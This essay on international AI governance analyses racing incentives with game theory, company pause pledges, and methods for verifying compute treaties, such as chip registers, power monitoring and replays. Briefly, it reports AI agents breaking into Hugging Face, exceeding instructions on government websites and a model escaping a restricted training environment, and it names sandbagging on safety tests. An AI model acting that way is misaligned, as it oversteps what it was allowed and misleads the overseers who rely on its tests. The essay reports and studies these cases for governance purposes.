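There is very little evidence about the values of independent developers and hackers. No known survey of a representative sample covers which AI safety rules they would accept, and such a sample would be hard to draw because nobody has a list of them. Awad and colleagues think the Moral Machine's players resembled people who are online and interested in technology, so its results may be slightly better evidence about programmers than about whole nations. But its survey didn't include a question about whether players wrote software.

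Most other evidence is about software in general. In *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy described an ethic among early American programmers that included free access to information and mistrust of authority. In 2020 the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed nearly 1,200 contributors to free and open-source software. On average they spent about 2% of their contribution time on security, and most did not want to spend much more. They may care about security but find the work tedious, so a safety measure that needs a lot of unpaid testing would probably fail even if they agreed with its purpose.

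Open-source developers also disagree among themselves. In 2022 an international project of more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a language model whose licence forbids certain harmful uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that restrict what people use software for. Both groups want outsiders to be able to study and improve AI, but they disagree about whether its creators should restrict its use. This conflict of values can divide people who share a nationality and an employer.

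Criminals' interests are a better guide to their behaviour than the values they profess. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several ransomware gangs promised not to attack hospitals, but attacks on hospitals continued. Some Russian-speaking gangs have been more consistent about sparing computers in Russia and neighbouring countries, probably because attacks there would prompt the local police to investigate.

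### Which rules survive

Differences in values matter to a global solution only if the harm can cross a border. Germany can forbid self-driving cars from choosing victims by age while Brazil allows it, because a car in Berlin doesn't endanger anyone in São Paulo. Countries can also set their own rules on how a chatbot should discuss religion with local users. Trying to impose one worldwide rule on such issues would create a dispute without making anyone much safer.

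When harm crosses borders, a common rule is most likely to last if everyone can recognise a violation. Rules against helping terrorists make biological weapons or letting an AI escape its operators' control meet this condition fairly well. So do technical requirements, such as testing a model for hacking ability before release, because two laboratories can compare results without agreeing about politics. These rules may still fail because of a government's interests rather than its values, for example if it wants an exemption for its own hackers or doesn't want to lose time to a competitor.

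Broad promises of fairness, transparency and human dignity can remain in the text of an agreement, but they become much less reliable when someone has to apply them. Negotiators can improve them by replacing each principle with a specific duty, such as publishing a model's test results. Some governments and companies may then refuse to sign, because they will see what they are being asked to disclose.

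Rules on political speech, disinformation and surveillance are the least likely to survive negotiation. Countries disagree about which conduct is harmful, and the effects cross borders, since a chatbot trained to avoid criticising one government can have users all over the world. A treaty requiring independent courts to oversee AI would meet similar trouble, because some governments would have to change their political systems to comply. Countries can leave these matters to agreements among states that already share the same institutions. If they included them in a treaty banning AI-designed pathogens, a dispute about censorship could block a rule that almost every government wants.

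## Will rivals hold back if others might not?

A government or company can want a rule and still break it for fear of being the only one to obey. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this fear. They look almost identical but lead to different advice about how to get rivals to slow down.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

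In both models, companies A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does best if it races while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Company A gains by racing, whatever company B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3, although each would get 4 if both held back. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own.

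In an assurance game, racing alone brings no extra reward, perhaps because the racer fears losing control of what it builds:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A wants to hold back if B does, so its choice depends on whether it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so A holds back only if p is above 75%. With ten rivals, any of whom could spoil the result by racing, A must be more than 75% sure that all ten will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to do so, since 0.972^10 is roughly 0.75.

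A small increase in the payoff from racing alone can greatly increase the trust A needs to hold back. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, A needs to be 86% sure that a single rival will hold back. If it is 4, A has no reason to hold back, however much it trusts the rival.

People who think AI development is a prisoner's dilemma want to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would turn the dilemma above into the assurance game. Sanctions and threats of sabotage have roughly this purpose. People who think rivals are already in an assurance game put more effort into inspections, shared tests and hotlines. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither game applies because any race to superintelligence ends in extinction. On their view, racing is worth 0 whatever the other side does, so the main task is to convince governments of the danger.

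Rivals can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 5 once, but if its rival then stops cooperating, it gets only 3 in each later round, compared with 4 for staying honest. A company does at least as well by staying honest if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. AI companies release new models every few months, which gives them many rounds. But if one of those models could give its owner a permanent lead, that round might be the last, and the threat of later retaliation would not deter cheating.

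Public statements often fit more than one game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma because a company or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that risk exists in the assurance game too. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Someone who expects no restraint from China would race in either game. President Trump gave a different reason later that month. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes him as saying the country was leading China "by a lot" and reports that he said it would stay ahead. Proof that China had stopped might change Bessent's mind, but it would be less likely to persuade someone who prefers a lead to joint restraint.

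### A race in which safety costs speed

Real developers can also race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions developers would give up to finish first.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

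A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level. If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their hostility. It falls as µ grows, because cutting safety then makes less difference to who wins.

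Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving hostility lowers the danger in every case, and adding teams usually raises it. But when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, more teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win. In most situations, Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge and build trust.

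In this model, a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals that rivals monitor each other. But the model deals with information about skill, and players in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals are holding back. An inspector could make restraint easier by reporting only that a rival has stopped training, because the leader may hurry if it also learns that the rival is a month behind.

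The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that a fuller model could include uncertain information, unequal hostility and gradual changes in safety. In the current model, teams can't negotiate, every precaution slows them down, and accidents can happen only after someone wins. Real companies can talk to each other and learn from accidents during the race, and some safety work makes their products easier to sell. The finding that hostile, crowded races are more dangerous seems likely to hold with these changes. The effect of information is less certain, because even in the table, which of the two right-hand columns is safer depends on how hostile the teams are.

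### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have planned for careless rivals in their safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

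One sensible argument for this clause is that if criminals can already use an unprotected model, a careful company that withholds a similar one may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and a rival's scored 40, OpenAI could in principle drop to 41 and still be ahead.

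The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks if several companies use it. If a careless company's model created a 10% chance of catastrophe, and ten other companies each relaxed their safeguards and added an independent 1% chance, the total would rise to about 19%, even though each of the ten could call its own addition small.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

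The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic made the change openly, and its argument about careless rivals may be right. But competition was an obvious danger in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing hurts the company. Other companies now have less reason to believe similar promises, which makes the 75% threshold harder to reach.

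*Coordinated Pausing*, the paper behind Alaga and Schuett's scheme for joint pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities, so agreement in principle is not the main difficulty. Laws may preserve some of the companies' promises better than the companies do, because a company can rewrite its own policy in a day but can't repeal a law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

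### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's framework had also promised stronger safeguards during development for any model with "critical" abilities, whether or not the company planned to release it. By 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company thought its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in any research-cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted the jobs one at a time as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on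 hold when it published the account.

OpenAI reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the model runs it monitored. Under the new rules, staff had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

So OpenAI largely kept its promise about safeguards, but it was late with another. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the critical level, but on 18 August it was still rewriting them.

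No other leading developer joined the pause. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

OpenAI paused training again that month. Condon reported the decision alongside news that the company's agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI's incident report later linked the pause to a different event, a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI said it expected to pause again. In November it said it would train its most advanced models without an internet connection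 and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

In both cases, a company held back without any assurance that its competitors would. The tables above can explain this if a short pause is worth more than 0 even when rivals don't join it. OpenAI had to secure its computers anyway, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. If pausing alone is worth 2.5, a company should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to do the same, compared with 75% if pausing alone is worth 0.

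The same reasoning suggests that one company is unlikely to pause for long on its own. After two weeks OpenAI still had its customers and a new model to sell, but after two years it might have neither, and the payoff for restraint would again be close to 0. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. Freedman thought the time companies take would depend on market pressure and on how hard they find it to check a model's alignment (whether it reliably behaves as they intend).

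### The calls for joint pacing

By then, several companies had asked for a way to slow down together. In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might become able to design its own successors. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought that more time to prepare would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

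Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would probably join a slowdown if its closest rivals could prove that they had joined too. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. The companies would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a single company could stop immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

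Favaro and Clark's text combines the two games. A company that will stop when others verifiably stop is playing an assurance game. But they also wrote that the incentive to cheat quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues could take the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. Their answer is to make secret cheating impossible. If rivals could see someone cheating, they would start training again, and the cheater would gain only a brief lead.

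OpenAI took a different position that June. It wanted elected governments, not any one company, to decide the pace of AI development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of a new petition from AI workers.

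The petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition.

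Support was uneven. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was missing. Doubt about one company can be enough to prevent restraint. If nine rivals are certain to comply and the tenth has a 50% chance of complying, the chance of full compliance is 50%, below the 75% needed.

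Nate Soares criticised the petition for vagueness. He thought a phrase such as "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking, while some signatories meant human extinction. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as a way to get more signatures, which is Sunstein's approach again, applied to a fairly specific request. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed, thought an agreement could start with only the United States and China. That would require less trust, because each would have one rival to worry about instead of ten.

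Some later calls were for developers to act without waiting for a government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling safely at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until shared safety standards were in place. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call by state lawmakers for all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent checks.

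Altman told employees that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. A slower training schedule might free some chips for paying customers, so OpenAI may have had a commercial motive too. But whatever the motive, a pause would slow dangerous research as long as it lasted.

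### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than cooperating. It sees little chance of a binding agreement before then. The United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models. International bodies can't force either to comply, and even friendly governments disagree about the facts.

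Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than the largest private developers spend in a week.

The July break-in was a modest test of this argument, and its clearest effects were inside companies. OpenAI changed how it trained models, and Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who thought the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies viewed safe scaling. But Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before the disclosure, so the shock can't explain that call.

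American politicians responded mostly with statements and proposals. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the petition and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Others promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, but they had already decided in May to hold talks on AI. Trump still refused to slow development.

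As they did after Chernobyl, governments first agreed to warn each other, which is fairly easy to promise. The July break-in has not yet led either government to accept a binding limit that foreigners can check, which Chatham House considers the most difficult step.

Chatham House could reply that the break-in was too small to count as a crisis. It killed nobody, and many voters may never have heard of Hugging Face. This is fair, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because anyone can call a shock too small if governments fail to act. The argument would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance how much damage should be enough to make governments act.

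Waiting for a larger shock is dangerous even if Chatham House is right. If one serious AI accident in ten were impossible to recover from, a government that acted only after the third would have a 27% chance of acting too late. Governments can reduce that risk by drafting agreements and testing inspections now, so that both are ready to adopt when public opinion changes. The petition asks for this kind of preparation.

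### Do conditional promises cost anything?

A company risks little by offering to pause only if its rivals do, when it expects them to refuse. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises this suspicion about Anthropic. On 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Three days later it called for a pause mechanism, and on 9 June it released two new models. The analysis suggests that warnings about powerful AI also advertised Anthropic's technical lead to investors, and that a pause would protect the company from new competitors.

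Anthropic's release of new models is only weak evidence that it was insincere. It had said it would stop if others did, and they hadn't, so even a sincere company might have released them. An insincere company would have done the same, so we can infer little about Anthropic's sincerity from the promise itself.

The promise did cause Anthropic real problems, though they were small for a company worth almost $1 trillion. It gave employees and critics a standard to hold the company to, and it annoyed people close to the White House. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, complaining that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

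Rivals can learn more from actions that an insincere company would avoid than from promises. If half of all companies would honour a joint pause but every company promises to join one, each promise is only 50% likely to be genuine. But if 80% of sincere companies and only 20% of insincere ones accept outside inspection, a company that accepts it is 80% likely to be sincere. That is enough to pass the 75% threshold with a single rival, but far too little with ten.

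By this standard, the companies' record is mixed. Anthropic promised to help build the systems that a verifiable pause would need, and OpenAI accepted real delays in August and September. But New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, as Axios reported. OpenAI may prefer one federal rule to many state ones, but opposing audits at home makes it harder for a competitor, let alone a foreign government, to believe OpenAI would accept inspections during a pause.

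## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

An offer to accept inspections reassures rivals only if the inspectors could detect cheating. They would need to know who holds advanced chips, what those chips are running, and whether a finished model passed the agreed tests. Most proposals start with the chips because they have to be made, shipped, powered and cooled, which is harder to hide than copying software or data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think this makes chips easier to control than data or algorithms. The United Nations (2025) also calls computing power one of the most promising things to check.

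Inspectors must also avoid learning too much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would prove that a country is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Real methods miss some cheating or reveal more than they need to, and many do both.

### How large is a violation?

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's listed speed. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10^21, so completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips. The table uses a cost of about $31,000 and a power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling.

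| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $900 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $9 million |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $90,000 |

A state or a large company could afford any of these. A state could also put 29,000 chips underground, give them their own power station and threaten staff who might talk. A company would leave purchase orders, electricity bills and a payroll that its government can demand to see. Some governments can already check on developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's frontier AI law lets public bodies verify companies' safety claims.

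A small group would struggle to buy 29,000 chips, but a well-funded start-up or criminal gang could obtain 290. Renting 290 chips for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million, so cloud providers would have to know who their customers are. Someone who only wants to alter a published open-weight model needs far fewer chips and might never appear in a register.

The compute limit in a treaty determines whom inspectors have to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching those limits in 100 days would take between 290 and 290,000 chips. A cheater willing to wait two years could reach 10^24 FLOP with only forty chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that two years is about the longest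 run worth starting under a treaty like MIRI's, because a run started later with better methods would overtake a longer one.

Better algorithms reduce all these numbers. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate the MIRI researchers cite, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take fewer than 10,000 in a year and 290 in just over four years. Satellites reliably reveal only sites with roughly 10,000 chips or more, so a rule could become hard to police within a year of governments signing it.

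The MIRI draft's ban on research into better algorithms would allow more time. Parshall uses an estimate that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under such a ban. At that rate, the number of chips would fall below 10,000 in about two years and seven months and reach 290 in 11 years. Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites.

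Counting training compute can also miss a dangerous system because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by doing more computing each time it answers a question.

### Chip registers

A register would record every advanced chip from the factory to the building that houses it. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new production, or halt production if tracking failed.

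Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a public count that linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If those were all as fast as H100s, they could do about 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses, but there are enough for a secret project.

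Smuggling makes it harder to check compliance without exposing secrets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes US charges against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending the servers on to China. That would be about 80,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the size of China's total stock is unknown. A complete register would show it, but China would have to declare any smuggled chips, and American investigators could use the entries to find the suppliers.

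Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near that server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine reply in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore says this method needs better chip security. Inspectors who count chips and install cameras could start without any new technology.

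### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can find a large data centre without its owner's permission. Analysts look for substations, cooling equipment and rows of backup generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The images show construction and allow a rough estimate of capacity, but they don't show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing.

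Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

A government might also try to hide chips where satellites can't see them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser considered a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. Heat sensors would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water, but the operators would struggle to keep it running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians can't replug a cable inside a sealed underwater capsule.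 Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are more likely hiding places.

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use less power when they are closed, so a constant load stands out. Utilities have already found hidden users of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

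A cheater could hide the chips' electricity use by putting them behind the meter of a business that already uses much more. But 20,000 chips at one site would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, that use enough power to disguise that.

The cheater could instead spread the chips out, but more sites give inspectors more chances to find one. Splitting 29,000 chips into groups of 16 takes about 1,800 sites. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one by visiting a random 0.17% of possible hosts. With 290 chips there are about 18 sites, and inspectors would have to visit 15% of the hosts for the same chance. Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, the United States would need about 30,000 inspections a year, similar to the number its workplace safety agency makes.

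Power monitoring works better for a government policing its own territory than for one checking on a rival. A foreign government can't read the meters without the host country's help, and a state that wanted to cheat could falsify the records or generate power off the grid. The records also show when factories are busy, which their owners may want to keep secret.

### Site inspections and limits on links

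As soon as a country lets them into a declared data centre, inspectors can start counting the chips, sealing the equipment and installing cameras. But they can't tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they may learn a lot about the building's layout and security. Under Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and the inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

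Restricting the connections between chips is less drastic. During training, chips have to exchange large updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but would contribute little to a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and switches but not the code, so the owner would keep most of its secrets. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

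But developers are learning to train models over slower connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, a 200-gigabyte update takes about a minute to send, which matters little when updates are rare. Parshall finds that this limit barely hinders cheaters except at the smallest sites. An effective limit would have to be much stricter, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had added another cable.

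### Monitoring hardware and replays

Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can keep data secret while proving which program ran. Monitoring inside the chip could give the fullest record of its work, but every country would have to trust the chip's designer, because no one can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to trust monitors made by Nvidia, and the United States those made by Huawei. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

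A separate device beside the chip is easier for both sides to examine. It could record the data passing between chips or measure their power use, and it wouldn't need the most advanced manufacturing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. This method cannot detect chips that a country has never declared.

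Inspectors could use these records to check a developer's account of its work by repeating some of it:

1. During training, the developer's equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data. The codes don't reveal the data, but the developer can't change the data later without the codes ceasing to match.
2. The developer declares what its chips were doing.
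3. Inspectors choose parts of the declared work at random, and the developer sends the code and data for those parts to a data centre that both sides trust.
4. The data centre checks the codes, repeats the work and compares the results.
5. Inspectors calculate whether the chip time they can't account for would be enough for a forbidden run.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8% of the yearly capacity of a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could rule it out by accounting for more than 92% of the chip time. If the developer disguised the run with false records, replaying 37 records chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including a false one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.08% of the capacity, and the same confidence would take about 3,800 replays. Falling thresholds therefore make known data centres harder to check too.

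Both calculations assume that a replay always exposes a false record. But fake code and data could be designed to pass such checks, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An accurate record can also fail to match its replay exactly, because chips may give slightly different results when they repeat a computation.

Engineers are now building early verification systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot replay system, which runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The paper also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitors and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial reason to be optimistic, so results from a team trying to break the equipment should be more informative.

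### Model tests and employees

An agreement might also require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would need to be sure they are testing the model the developer will release, not a safer copy. The developer could use a cryptographic commitment to prove that the tested and released models are identical. Confidential computing could run the approved test without showing the model to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of these techniques soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

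The tests themselves may be a bigger problem. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the open challenges. If a model does this, inspectors could have perfect proof of its score, but the score would understate what the model can do.

Employees can report things that no device records, such as a secret site or a faked test. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with less than 10% if only ten people are involved. A government that threatens informers' families could make these chances much lower.

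Interviews let inspectors compare different people's accounts, though some people will lie successfully. Interviews and whistleblowing can both expose secrets unrelated to compliance, so Baker and colleagues favour narrowly defined, non-public channels for whistleblowers.

### What could governments use now?

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip registers | Usable now for new chips; old and smuggled ones would take longer to find |
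| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites |
| Power monitoring | Usable where the host country and its utilities cooperate |
| Site inspections | Usable as soon as a country admits inspectors |
| Limits on links | Need minor changes to existing equipment |
| Devices beside chips | Pilots exist; development estimates range from several months to two years |
| New monitors inside chips | Several years away |
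| Replays | Pilots exist; wider use needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure model tests | Basic versions are possible, but states might defeat them |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, any one of which might be enough. But they expect cheats to be able to get around the layers that rely on hardware until engineers make substantial progress.

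Scher and Thiergart also say that most methods need years of research, but they think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to. Inspectors with generous access can do much of what the missing technology would do, but a government that wants to keep inspectors out has to wait for the technology.

Hidden sites are the main exception. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

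Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. If each of Parshall's 30,000 inspections cost $5,000, the total would be $150 million a year, about a sixth of the price of the chips for a single 10^26 FLOP run. Slower computing could cost more. If monitoring slowed $100 billion worth of chips by 5%, the lost capacity would be worth $5 billion.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these methods together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Official work is further behind, and the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* tracker lists no existing initiative that covers compliance mechanisms.

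### Inspection as espionage
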